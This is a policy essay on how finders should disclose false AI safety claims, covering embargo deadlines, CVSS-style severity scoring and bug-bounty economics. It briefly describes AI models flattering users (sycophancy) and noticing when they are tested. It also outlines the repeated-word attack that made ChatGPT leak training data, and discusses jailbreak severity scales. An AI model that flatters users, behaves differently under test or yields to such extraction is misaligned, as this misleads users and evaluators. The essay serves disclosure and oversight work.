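In July 2025 the team said it would begin announcing each bug within about a week of reporting it (Willis, 2025). The notice would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but give no technical details. Companies that build on someone else's component would then know that a fix might be coming. Willis argued that the notice would not help attackers, because the team would withhold until the deadline anything that could materially help them find the bug. Willis conceded that the notice could bring unwelcome attention to vendors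 with no such companies downstream, but hoped that the industry was no longer alarmed just because a vulnerability existed.

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced most of these rules with a single one. From 13 November 2026, the team publishes every vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The exceptions are bugs that attackers are already using (which have a separate policy), bugs that someone else has made public, and cases where the vendor asks for publication. The team will still consider rare exceptions for hardware.

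The main reason is that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner. They also help attackers work out what a patch repaired, so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay as roughly zero. The 30 days after a patch therefore no longer protected users who were slow to install it. Both economic models above support this reasoning, since secrecy is less useful when attackers don't need the report.

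The vendors that Project Zero consulted feared that an abrupt change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers while they were still improving their processes, and would force them to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. They were also concerned that some vendors might decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. The simplified example shows why that last concern is reasonable. If attacks during secrecy cost $4,000 a day instead of $1,000, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 40. Any shorter deadline, such as 30 days, would only expose customers for longer, because this vendor takes 40 days to patch even under full publicity. For 30 days to make sense, patching also has to become quicker and cheaper, which Project Zero hopes a gradual timetable will achieve.

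Two other parts of the new policy are relevant to safety claims. Silvanovich ignores a bug's severity when setting the publication date, because severity affects how much damage the bug does, not how likely attackers are to find it. The team also no longer judges whether a bug has been fixed before publishing. Doing so used to take several messages with the vendor, especially for code running on the vendor's own servers, and the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. AI developers' models also run mostly on their own servers. A dispute about whether a reworded card has corrected an overstatement could last much longer, and setting a date that doesn't depend on the answer avoids it.

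### When the defect is a false statement

Someone who learns that a safety claim is false can often act the same day by choosing another product, adding their own check, or no longer trusting the model with a certain task, whereas a software customer who learns about a bug usually still needs the patch. These responses are the workarounds in Arora and colleagues' extension, and nearly everyone can use them when a safety claim is false.

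The comparison therefore needs another term. Let p be the daily harm from attackers if the report is public, s the daily harm from attackers who have found the problem themselves while it is secret, and r the daily harm to people who would stop relying on the claim if they knew it was false. Leaving aside the pressure on the developer, one more day of secrecy is worthwhile only if

p − s > r

An embargo is justified while early publication would help attackers more than continued reliance on the claim would hurt users. Nobody can measure either effect precisely, but it is often fairly clear which is larger.

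Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block detailed help with biological weapons, and a tester finds wording that defeats them on almost every request. Here p is very large. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed bugs partly by arguing that each is usually only one component of an attack and takes considerable work to exploit. A broad jailbreak may take no work, since anyone can paste it into a chat window. The developer can probably do something about it within weeks, such as training a filter to recognise the method. A private report and a deadline suit this case about as well as they suit a software bug.

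But only the method has to stay secret. The developer can withdraw or qualify its claim on the first day without publishing the jailbreak, and if it refuses, the finder can announce that the claim is under challenge, much as Project Zero announced that it had filed a report. After either step, people will know that a method exists and have more reason to look for it. The added risk is probably small for a chatbot that people jailbreak every week and larger for a safeguard that has withstood serious attempts. It has to be weighed against the benefit to customers and officials who are deciding how far to trust the safeguard.

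Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong, calls instead for the finder to publish more or less immediately. If a system card promises candid feedback and a tester shows that the model praises hopeless business plans, an attacker gains almost nothing from the report. Both p and s are close to zero, while users who take the praise seriously are harmed every day. If nobody knows how to remove the tendency, a deadline won't produce a solution sooner. The developer may have partial remedies, such as undoing a recent update, but it can apply those just as well after publication.

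The third case is a missing risk assessment. A company says in its safety framework that it will assess each new model for certain dangers before release, and a reader can't find an assessment for the latest one. Attackers would again learn nothing useful from a public report. But the company may have done the assessment without publishing it, or put it in another document, so a few days' notice would protect it from a mistaken accusation. Such notice is more like a journalist's request for comment than an embargo.

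A longer delay could do harm, because in 60 days the company might write the assessment and post it as though it had existed before the release. The finder should therefore save dated copies of the framework and the release page before contacting anyone. The months needed for a proper assessment don't justify a longer delay, because the company broke its promise when it released the model, and later work can't change that. The public has an interest in knowing that the assessment is missing while the model is in use and nobody outside the company can tell whether it is dangerous.

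A single deadline would be too long for two of these cases and possibly too short for the first, if the jailbreak is hard to block. But separate rules require someone to sort the reports, and a developer can gain time by persuading a finder that an embarrassing result is a security matter.

### How evaluators decide

Researchers at first adopted the disclosure deadline used for software vulnerabilities almost unchanged. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, eventually stopped and printed other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that about $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Some of the output contained real people's contact details. Under earlier extraction methods, ChatGPT had seemed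 much less prone to reproducing its training data than other models.

Researchers found on 11 July that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word could make it output memorised training text. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. The embargo was sensible for the prompt itself, since others could have used it to collect personal information and OpenAI could block it. It did much less for the underlying problem, because a filter against repeated words would not make the model forget the text. Users gained nothing from the wait on that point, and anyone assessing ChatGPT's privacy during those three months was working from a false impression.

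Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, now separates security vulnerabilities from other findings in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. It classifies a finding as a security vulnerability if the problem is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific technical fix is feasible. Most conventional security bugs meet these conditions, as do a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and failures concerning biological or offensive cyber capabilities.

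The developer generally hears about a security vulnerability first. For a publicly available system, Transluce will generally keep the vulnerability confidential for no more than 60 days after notifying the developer, unless both agree to a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the same vulnerability may affect other systems, Transluce may also notify their developers and hosts.

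Transluce classes everything else that concerns a model's behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and manipulation, as a "behavioral flaw". This includes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it, which can undermine the test results in a system card. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice of these flaws. It considers whether a specific fix exists or the problem is an unsolved scientific one, whether the developer is likely to fix it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Its example is a problem that would not help malicious actors much but that consumers should know about to choose a safer product.

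These questions are close to comparing p − s with r, and they give the expected answers for the jailbreak and the sycophantic model. The missing risk assessment falls outside the policy, which covers only what Transluce discovers while evaluating AI systems. The policy does cover a severe jailbreak of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But such a jailbreak may have no feasible fix and so may not count as a security vulnerability, even though it is among the most dangerous things an evaluator could publish. An exception addresses this by letting Transluce withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially where nobody can patch the system.

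The policy has two further exceptions. Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a promise not to sue, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to make that promise. Transluce may also withhold some examples, such as part of a set of jailbreak prompts, to check later whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the prompts it was shown.

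The exception for confidentiality agreements is more troubling. Transluce sometimes evaluates systems with privileged access, under contracts that may prevent it from following its own policy. It promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as those contracts allow. But outsiders often need such access to repeat a developer's tests, so confidentiality agreements may silence the people best able to prove an evaluation claim false. A contract could solve this by allowing the evaluator to state, after a fixed period, that a published claim is inaccurate, even if the supporting details remain confidential.

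Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, as Transluce summarises it, evaluators must publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. A published policy lets developers know what to expect and lets the public notice if an evaluator stays silent longer than it said it would. The summary mentions only vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether the requirement also covers sycophancy or misleading test results.

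Transluce uses judgement where Project Zero has switched to fixed rules. That is reasonable while an evaluator publishes a modest number of investigations and the findings differ greatly. But automated testing could produce many more, and every case-by-case decision lets a developer ask for more time. A simple default might reduce the problem. For example, an evaluator could give a few days' notice before publishing behavioural flaws, unless the developer can show that publication would help an attacker.

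### What OpenAI does when it is the finder

AI developers now report many bugs in other people's software, so they have to choose disclosure deadlines themselves. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities that the company finds in open-source and commercial products through AI analysis, manual review or its own use of the software. It sets no general deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which announced the policy that June, describes the timelines as "open-ended by default" and calls this a developer-friendly choice. The company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that might take longer to fix. It usually reports privately first but reserves the right to publish, for example when it decides that publishing is in the public interest.

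Project Zero drew the opposite conclusion from much the same trend. Both expected AI to find more bugs, but OpenAI emphasised the work this would create for maintainers, while Silvanovich emphasised how quickly attackers would find the bugs too. In the model, extra work for maintainers raises the cost of a quick patch and so lengthens the best deadline, while faster discovery by attackers shortens it. Maintainers of open-source software are often unpaid, so OpenAI's concern is serious. Still, Project Zero's researchers had already tried letting vendors set the schedule, with poor results.

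By October 2026 OpenAI had a more detailed plan for critical bugs in widely used software. In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, Zorz (2026) traces the plan to two months of work on flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The software's maintainers first confirm the bug with researchers and technical partners, build a fix, and use advanced models to look for ways to bypass it. Organisations that need a head start, such as hosting companies that have to test a temporary defence, hear next. Governments hear after them, followed by a wider group of distributors and operators once the plan is settled. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and continue to help. The maintainers make the final decision on early access, based on each organisation's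 role in protecting others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret.

The plan still has no fixed embargo period. Participants would revisit the timetable if attackers began using the bug, it leaked, a public patch revealed it, or a stalled repair increased the danger to users. Zorz reports that OpenAI is asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long embargoes should last.

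Much of this procedure, including the staged notice and the search for variants, would also apply to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. But if the problem is a false claim with no attacker involved, following it would mean telling more and more insiders while the claim's readers remained uninformed.

OpenAI's terms for people who report on OpenAI are different. When it opened its bug bounty in 2023, its disclosure policy told finders to keep the details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. Having a target makes these terms more favourable to finders in one respect than the terms OpenAI offers other vendors. But the policy did not let finders publish when they judged that the public interest required it, as OpenAI may when it reports to other vendors.

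The comparison applies only to security bugs. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE identifiers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its usage policies, and directs people who find them to separate channels for AI safety issues. Someone who disproves a claim in one of its system cards would also have to start with those channels.

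## Severity scores: how consistent they are and whether they fit safety claims

Whoever receives a report has to decide how serious the problem is. Software companies usually start with a CVSS score from 0 to 10. AI developers could grade false safety claims the same way, but trained people often disagree about CVSS scores even for ordinary bugs, and several of the inputs have no meaning for a claim.

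### How CVSS produces a number

The current version, 4.0, has eleven base metrics, set out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. Five describe how easy the attack is, and six describe the damage. *v3.1 vs v4.0*, an online comparison of two versions, applies them to Log4Shell, a 2021 bug in a logging library that many programs use:

- The attack works over a network, it is not complex, and it needs no special conditions.
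- The attacker needs no account, and nobody else has to click or open anything.
- The loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is high on the vulnerable system.
- All three losses are also high on other systems that the attacker can reach from there.

These are the worst possible answers, so the score is 10.0. If the damage stopped at the vulnerable system, it would be 9.3.

FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare their severity, and turned the resulting order into scores. The calculator looks up the score for a combination's group and subtracts a little if the combination is milder than the worst one in that group. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

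The base score uses worst-case values for factors that vary between customers or over time, such as how much a customer depends on the system. Customers can adjust the score to their own circumstances, but the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only base scores.

### Scoring a false claim about refusals

Suppose a system card states that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with malware, but a careful test finds that it refuses 80%. The attack vector is "network", as it would be for any hosted chatbot. Complexity is low because the attacker only has to ask. User interaction is "none" because the attacker doesn't need a second person to do anything, such as open a file.

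The damage metrics are harder to apply. The model revealed no confidential data, nobody altered the system, and the system kept running. A rater who reads the metrics literally would answer "none" to all six, which gives a score of 0.0. Another rater might count a failed safeguard as a loss of integrity, which gives 6.9 if they rate the loss low and 8.7 if they rate it high. The same report could therefore be graded None, Medium or High, and CVSS has no rule for choosing between these readings.

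The metrics also leave out what the developer claimed. The same model would get the same score whether its developer had promised 99% or made no promise. If the false claim is that staff review every blocked request, there is no system to attack, and none of the eleven questions has a sensible answer.

### How far trained raters agree

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four security problems each from short descriptions. Participants averaged 6.5 years of experience with CVSS. The survey used version 3.1 and focused on common types of bug that experts had called difficult to rate, so its results may exaggerate everyday disagreement.

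Raters split roughly 60 to 40 on "scope" (whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component) for all five bugs where the researchers examined it. For one common website bug, 58% thought a victim had to do something for the attack to work, and most of the rest disagreed. The agreement coefficient there was 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement.

One of the bugs, in Google Chrome, shows how much these splits matter. Version 3.1 used an explicit formula, with an exploitability part and an impact part. With the answers in FIRST's own worked example, they are

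8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

The sum, 8.71, rounds up to 8.8, which is High. About 30% of raters thought the attack was local rather than over a network. Their answer changes the first 0.85 to 0.55 and lowers the score to 7.8. About 40% chose the other answer on scope, which by itself raises the score to 9.6, or Critical. Version 4.0 has since replaced scope with separate ratings for other systems, which may reduce this disagreement.

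Individual raters were not consistent over time either. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity grade. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 fell into a different grade. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

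The most relevant result for safety claims concerns two items that attackers could not exploit on their own: a missing protective setting and a server that reveals its software version. A problem that causes no damage should score zero, but fewer than one rater in ten gave either item a zero. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" access to get a low score. Raters scoring a false statement with CVSS would probably also pick a number that felt right and then choose inputs to produce it.

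Published scores conflict too. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) found that the NVD and the organisations that assign CVE identifiers gave conflicting scores for 26,931 of 43,997 bugs, or 61%. Microsoft's own ratings differed within 75 of 159 groups of bugs to which it had given the same description, weakness type and affected product.

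Some of these differences are legitimate. A bug can be less dangerous in a product that ships with extra protection switched on. In other cases the vendor knows something the NVD's analysts don't, and the analysts may assume the worst when a description lacks detail. Agreement has improved since January 2025, as descriptions became longer. The share of organisations whose typical rating differed from the NVD's in at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%. But Zhang and colleagues counted the NVD as agreeing whenever it published no rating of its own, so part of the fall could be due to the NVD rating fewer bugs.

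### Scores designed for AI

CVSS scores may also fail to separate serious attacks on language models from minor ones. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 such attacks with CVSS and other established systems, and the scores hardly varied. Their explanation is that many of the scoring inputs don't suit these attacks, which is more plausible than all 56 being equally serious. A company can't use nearly identical scores to decide which reports to deal with first.

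OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the latest draft in March. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, used the earlier version 0.5. In that version, raters give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features that can make an attack worse, including autonomy, memory, use of tools and the ability to modify itself. The total is averaged with the CVSS score and multiplied by factors for how mature the attack is and how well existing defences work. One threat, in which misleading information steers a shopping agent before its user approves a purchase, scored 8.3 on CVSS and 6.5 on the ten features:

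(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 × 1.0 ≈ 7.2

The 0.97 is for an attack shown only in a demonstration, and the 1.0 means no defences are assumed. Because of the averaging, Log4Shell in a program with none of the ten features would score only 5.0, or Medium, even with both multipliers at their maximum, though AIVSS is not meant for such programs.

Eight independent raters each rated 15 of 25 threats using the same rubric. Their answers led to the original rater's severity grade in 111 of 120 cases, which is much closer agreement than the CVSS survey would suggest. The raters had practised on two examples, and the questionnaire fixed the setting of each threat. The researchers calculated the grades from these answers, so raters could disagree about several inputs and still get the same grade. The result suggests that a detailed rubric and some practice help, but it doesn't show that the raters agreed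 about each threat's features.

Microsoft uses a simpler method, introduced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). A table lists common types of AI vulnerability with a severity for each, and Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. A table is probably easier to apply consistently than eleven separate judgements, but it has no severity for types of problem it doesn't list.

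Other scales rate jailbreaks by what they produce. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the scale used by 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models. Its modules rate how much prohibited content a model outputs, from 0 to 100, in areas such as illicit drugs and chemical weapons. These ratings feed into a score from 0 to 10.

A government's decision can depend on how serious a jailbreak is. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* recounts that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026 over an alleged narrow jailbreak. When the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Raters add up points for four things:

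- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

Staff can raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is zero regardless of the other answers. Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example. A jailbreak that made a model find the bug in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output today would score zero because every scanner already detects the bug.

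This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it doesn't measure whether a claim is true. Anthropic published the scale with a list of requests that its filters are meant to block, including ransomware. If someone got the model to write ransomware no better than what is already freely available, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though the filter had failed to block something Anthropic said it was meant to block.

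The fourth item also scores false claims in the wrong direction. It gives a jailbreak a lower score if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, but a false claim does harm for longer if the finder keeps the error secret.

### Grading the statement

Intigriti, a bounty platform, thinks CVSS still suits many AI security findings but AI safety findings need scoring specific to each customer. The obvious things to grade in a false claim are how far it departs from reality, who relies on it, what they decided because of it, and what harm could follow. The points below are only an illustration.

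| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the statement | None | Small gap or missing qualification | Large gap | What it describes never happened |
| Who relies on it | Nobody likely | A few specialists | Many customers or an official body | The general public |
| Decision based on it | None | One person's choice of product | An organisation's purchase or use | Release or regulation of a model |
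| Possible harm | None | Limited and reversible | Serious for people or organisations | Large-scale loss of life |

The total runs from 0 to 12. If the departure is zero, the total is zero too, because the statement was accurate.

Securities law has a similar concept, materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. SB 53 uses the same concept in its ban on "materially" false statements.

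A small error can be material. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies not to dismiss an error just because it was below 5%, since even a small error can turn a loss into a profit. Similarly, reporting a score of 19% on a dangerous-capability test when the true score was 21% is a small error unless the developer's danger threshold is 20%. Raters should therefore count a gap as large if it crosses a threshold that the developer has set.

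Materiality depends on what a reasonable reader would consider important, so a critic can establish it without showing that anyone relied on the statement or was harmed by it. That would help someone challenging a system card, who can rarely find out who read it. But materiality is a yes-or-no test and can't rank two material falsehoods, which is why the illustrative scale includes reliance and harm. US courts also tend to treat vague corporate optimism as immaterial, so a claim of "robust safeguards" would probably be considered immaterial too.

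### Two reports in opposite order

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that gets expert-level help with many kinds of cyberattack, takes no skill to use, and is already circulating online. Suppose also that the developer had warned in its system card that outside testers defeated the filter this way, and that customers should not rely on the filter to stop attackers.

One sentence in another company's card states that an outside laboratory tested whether the released model could help with cyberattacks and found it below the company's danger threshold. The laboratory had tested only an earlier version, and nobody tested the released one. Officials had read the card and decided not to run their own tests.

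| | Disclosed jailbreak | False statement about testing |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 0.0 to 8.7, depending on the reading | 0.0 |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | CJS-4 | No jailbreak to score |
| Departure | 0 | 3 |
| Reliance | Not counted | 2 |
| Decision | Not counted | 3 |
| Possible harm | Not counted | 2 |
| Total for the claim | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Such disagreement between scoring systems isn't unusual. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for ranking software vulnerabilities and found essentially no agreement beyond chance, because the systems assess different things. A developer needs the jailbreak score to decide how quickly to repair the filter, and the claim score to decide how urgently to tell readers they were misled. If the first card had promised that the filter would stop such attacks, the jailbreak would rank high on both.

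Scoring the disclosed jailbreak zero could encourage developers to write that any safeguard may fail and then treat every jailbreak as disclosed. A warning should therefore count only if it is specific enough for a reader to expect roughly the failure that occurred. The second report's grade should stay the same even if someone later tests the released model and finds that it was below the threshold all along. The officials gave up their own tests because they were relying on a test that never took place, and nobody knew at the time that the model was safe.

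Raters could easily disagree about this scale as much as they do about CVSS. They would often have to guess at reliance, and "large gap" is no clearer than "scope". Worked examples and practice would probably help, as they seem to have done with AIVSS. Fewer grades might help too; the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON trial used only two levels of payment. Publishing the four answers with the total would at least let a developer and a critic see which one they disagree about.

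## What payment records show: software bounties and rewards for reporting false statements

Software vendors usually pay more for bugs graded as more severe. AI developers or a government could pay the same way for reports that a safety claim is false. Both kinds of payment have precedents. Economists have studied software bounties for more than a decade, and since 1863 the United States has paid people who expose false statements.

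### What a bounty buys

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bug bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 Chrome bounties, an average of roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 Firefox bounties, an average of roughly $3,000 each. Bounty recipients found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over the period, and 24% of those in Firefox's.

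Each programme therefore cost about $190,000 a year, roughly what a company might spend on one experienced engineer, including overheads. Finifter and colleagues concluded that both compared well with hiring full-time researchers, and SecurityWeek reported their estimate of the advantage as between two and hundreds of times. A full comparison would also count the hours staff spent checking reports. Finders rarely made a living from the rewards, and most who earned a reward earned only one.

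These returns tend to shrink. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, followed 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform up to February 2016. Discoveries peaked soon after launch and then fell with time t roughly as t^−0.4, so week 40 would bring about 40% as many as week 4. Doubling the number of finders slightly more than doubled the bugs found, but each finder soon ran out of bugs to find. By the researchers' measure, the expected payoff at a finder's tenth bug was about a third of the payoff at the first if the finder stayed with one programme. It was about one and a half times as high for someone who moved between programmes.

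Bug finders therefore have a good reason to leave existing programmes when a new one opens. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, doubted this result because companies may join a platform when its existing programmes are doing well, which would distort the comparison. They used the number of recent data breaches to predict launches, assuming that breaches prompt companies to start bounties but don't otherwise affect how many reports existing programmes receive. They found that new programmes had no statistically significant effect on the number of reports existing ones received. But they also found that programmes receive fewer reports as they age, so a bounty on safety claims would probably attract most of its checks just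 after a developer published a new system card. Older cards for models still in use would get less attention.

### Whether higher pay brings more reports

Sridhar and Ng, the latter a HackerOne employee, studied the company's private records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated that raising bounties by 10% brings 1% to 2% more valid reports, a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. A typical programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling its bounties would add only about half a report a month. Sridhar and Ng concluded that finders mostly want something other than money, such as experience or a reputation. They lacked reliable data on the severity of the bugs and on how much of each company's software was open to testing, and said they had probably underestimated the elasticity as a result.

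A more recent study suggests that higher pay mainly changes which bugs people look for. Google increased its rewards in July 2024, raising the maximum for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them at Google, analysed 957 bugs that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. Reports judged exceptional in quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports of bugs in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. There was no significant increase in two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same.

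For all bugs rated High or Critical, the elasticity was 0.24, close to Sridhar and Ng's figure. It was 1.34 for reports of exceptional quality and 7.24 for the most sensitive systems, though the 7.24 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that many finders report bugs they happen to come across, while professionals go where the pay justifies weeks of work. Checking a published failure rate properly takes that kind of sustained work, so small rewards might bring in many screenshots but few careful tests.

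Finders' own answers partly contradict the idea that money is secondary. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 bounty hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Hunters rated rewards and learning as the most important benefits and put reputation near the bottom. When choosing between programmes, they cared most about scope, meaning what they were allowed to test. They most resented poor communication, including unresponsive companies and disputes over how a company had graded a bug. They also valued legal safe harbours.

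These answers can be consistent with a low elasticity. A hunter may care a lot about money and still ignore a 10% rise in bounties at one company, because the chance of finding anything there matters more. The survey also reached mostly successful hunters, since the researchers recruited many of them from people with recent public reports. It probably missed people who gave up after getting no reply to their reports.

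### What these records leave out

Companies choose whether to run a bounty, and the ones that do are probably better prepared to fix what people find, so their results can't show what would happen if every company had to run one. Finifter and colleagues could calculate the share of patched vulnerabilities that came from bounties, but not the share of all vulnerabilities, because nobody can count the ones that haven't been found. When reports to an old programme decline, the software may have become safer, the remaining bugs may be harder to find, or the finders may have moved on.

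The same problem would affect a bounty on safety claims. If a developer offered $10,000 for each false sentence in its system card and paid nobody for a year, the card might be accurate, the reward might be too small for the work, or the developer might have excluded the sentences it was least sure of. A useful record would at least include the number of reports, the grounds for each rejection and the claims that finders could not test.

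### The flood of reports in 2026

Bounties have always attracted many invalid reports. The volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, had received 477 bounty reports by October 2024, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). They confirmed 73 (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and paid out $84,260.

Language models then made a plausible report almost free to write. The confirmed share at curl fell below 5% in 2025, and the project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. Other programmes tightened their rules:

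- Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. As Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains, the project began to require a minimum "Signal", HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's past reports. From 19 February, newcomers with no score could not use HackerOne to report to the project at all and had to contact its security team over Slack.
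- Bugcrowd announced permanent bans in March for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, according to Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*.
- Apple limited how many reports a person can have open at once. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, notes the concern that this could delay credible reports.
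- Google suspended its bounty for open-source software on 1 October until 2027. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reports.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, reorganised its bounty programme to favour people with a record of finding bugs. From 27 July 2026, it pays the public $250 for a low-severity bug and $10,000 for a critical one, while members of an invitation-only group get $1,000 for a low-severity bug and at least $30,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). To qualify for the group, a person needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a track record can make up to four submissions while they establish one.

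Bounties haven't collapsed everywhere. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even as it lowered many individual rewards for Chrome.

After curl stopped paying bounties, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, wrote on 12 February that reports had become less frequent, though some machine-written junk still arrived. By April, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), submissions were running at about double the 2025 rate without any bounty, and the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16%. Nearly all the submissions showed signs of AI use. It is hard to tell from this whether money had attracted the junk, because AI tools improved over the same months and the project changed its reporting platform twice.

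Better reports still take time to process. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's security reports described an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). A bounty on safety claims would probably receive many similar reports, describing real misbehaviour by a model that doesn't contradict anything its developer wrote. Maintainers also seem to treat reports differently depending on AI's role. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) covers 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Reports that people wrote with AI help received more checking, while those in which AI had discovered the bug received less follow-up.

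### What the new rules would do to reports about claims

Oyama and colleagues modeled a drawback of rules against junk reports. In their model, honest finders and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. A new rule, such as requiring a working demonstration, makes taking part harder for finders, so some leave. Attackers never use the platform, so the rule doesn't burden them, and they win the race more often. The vendor loses more from attacks but spends less on checking reports.

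In the researchers' main example, a stricter rule cuts the number of expert finders from about 26 to 9. If β is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of search effort generates, their figures imply that the vendor's total cost changes by roughly

1.18 − 5.6β

in the model's own units. The rule therefore helps the vendor only if β is above about 0.21. The threshold is higher for vendors that would lose more from a breach. Oyama and colleagues assumed that reports increase in proportion to search effort, and the exact threshold means nothing outside the model. They also found that a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the stricter rule at the values they used, because it can reduce the number of finders itself by paying less.

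Often no attacker is racing to exploit a false safety claim, and most of the harm falls on the people who read it. A developer setting the rules for reports would pay the full cost of checking them but bear little of that harm, so it would tend to make the rules too strict.

A track-record requirement suits people who look for bugs every week, but it works badly for a former employee who knows that a company never ran a test it described and who will make only one such report. Requiring a demonstration can also exclude sound evidence. Oyama and colleagues give the example of GitGuardian, a security company that reported leaked private keys. The people checking its reports wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, which would have required an actual attack, and closed the reports without paying. Someone reporting a false statement about a company's internal conduct could similarly be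 asked for documents they have no right to take.

A refundable deposit might be a better filter. Cantina, another bounty platform, keeps the deposit if a report is spam or low-effort AI output but returns it if an honest report turns out to be wrong. A deposit would still discourage people without much money, and someone other than the developer would need to decide which reports were honest.

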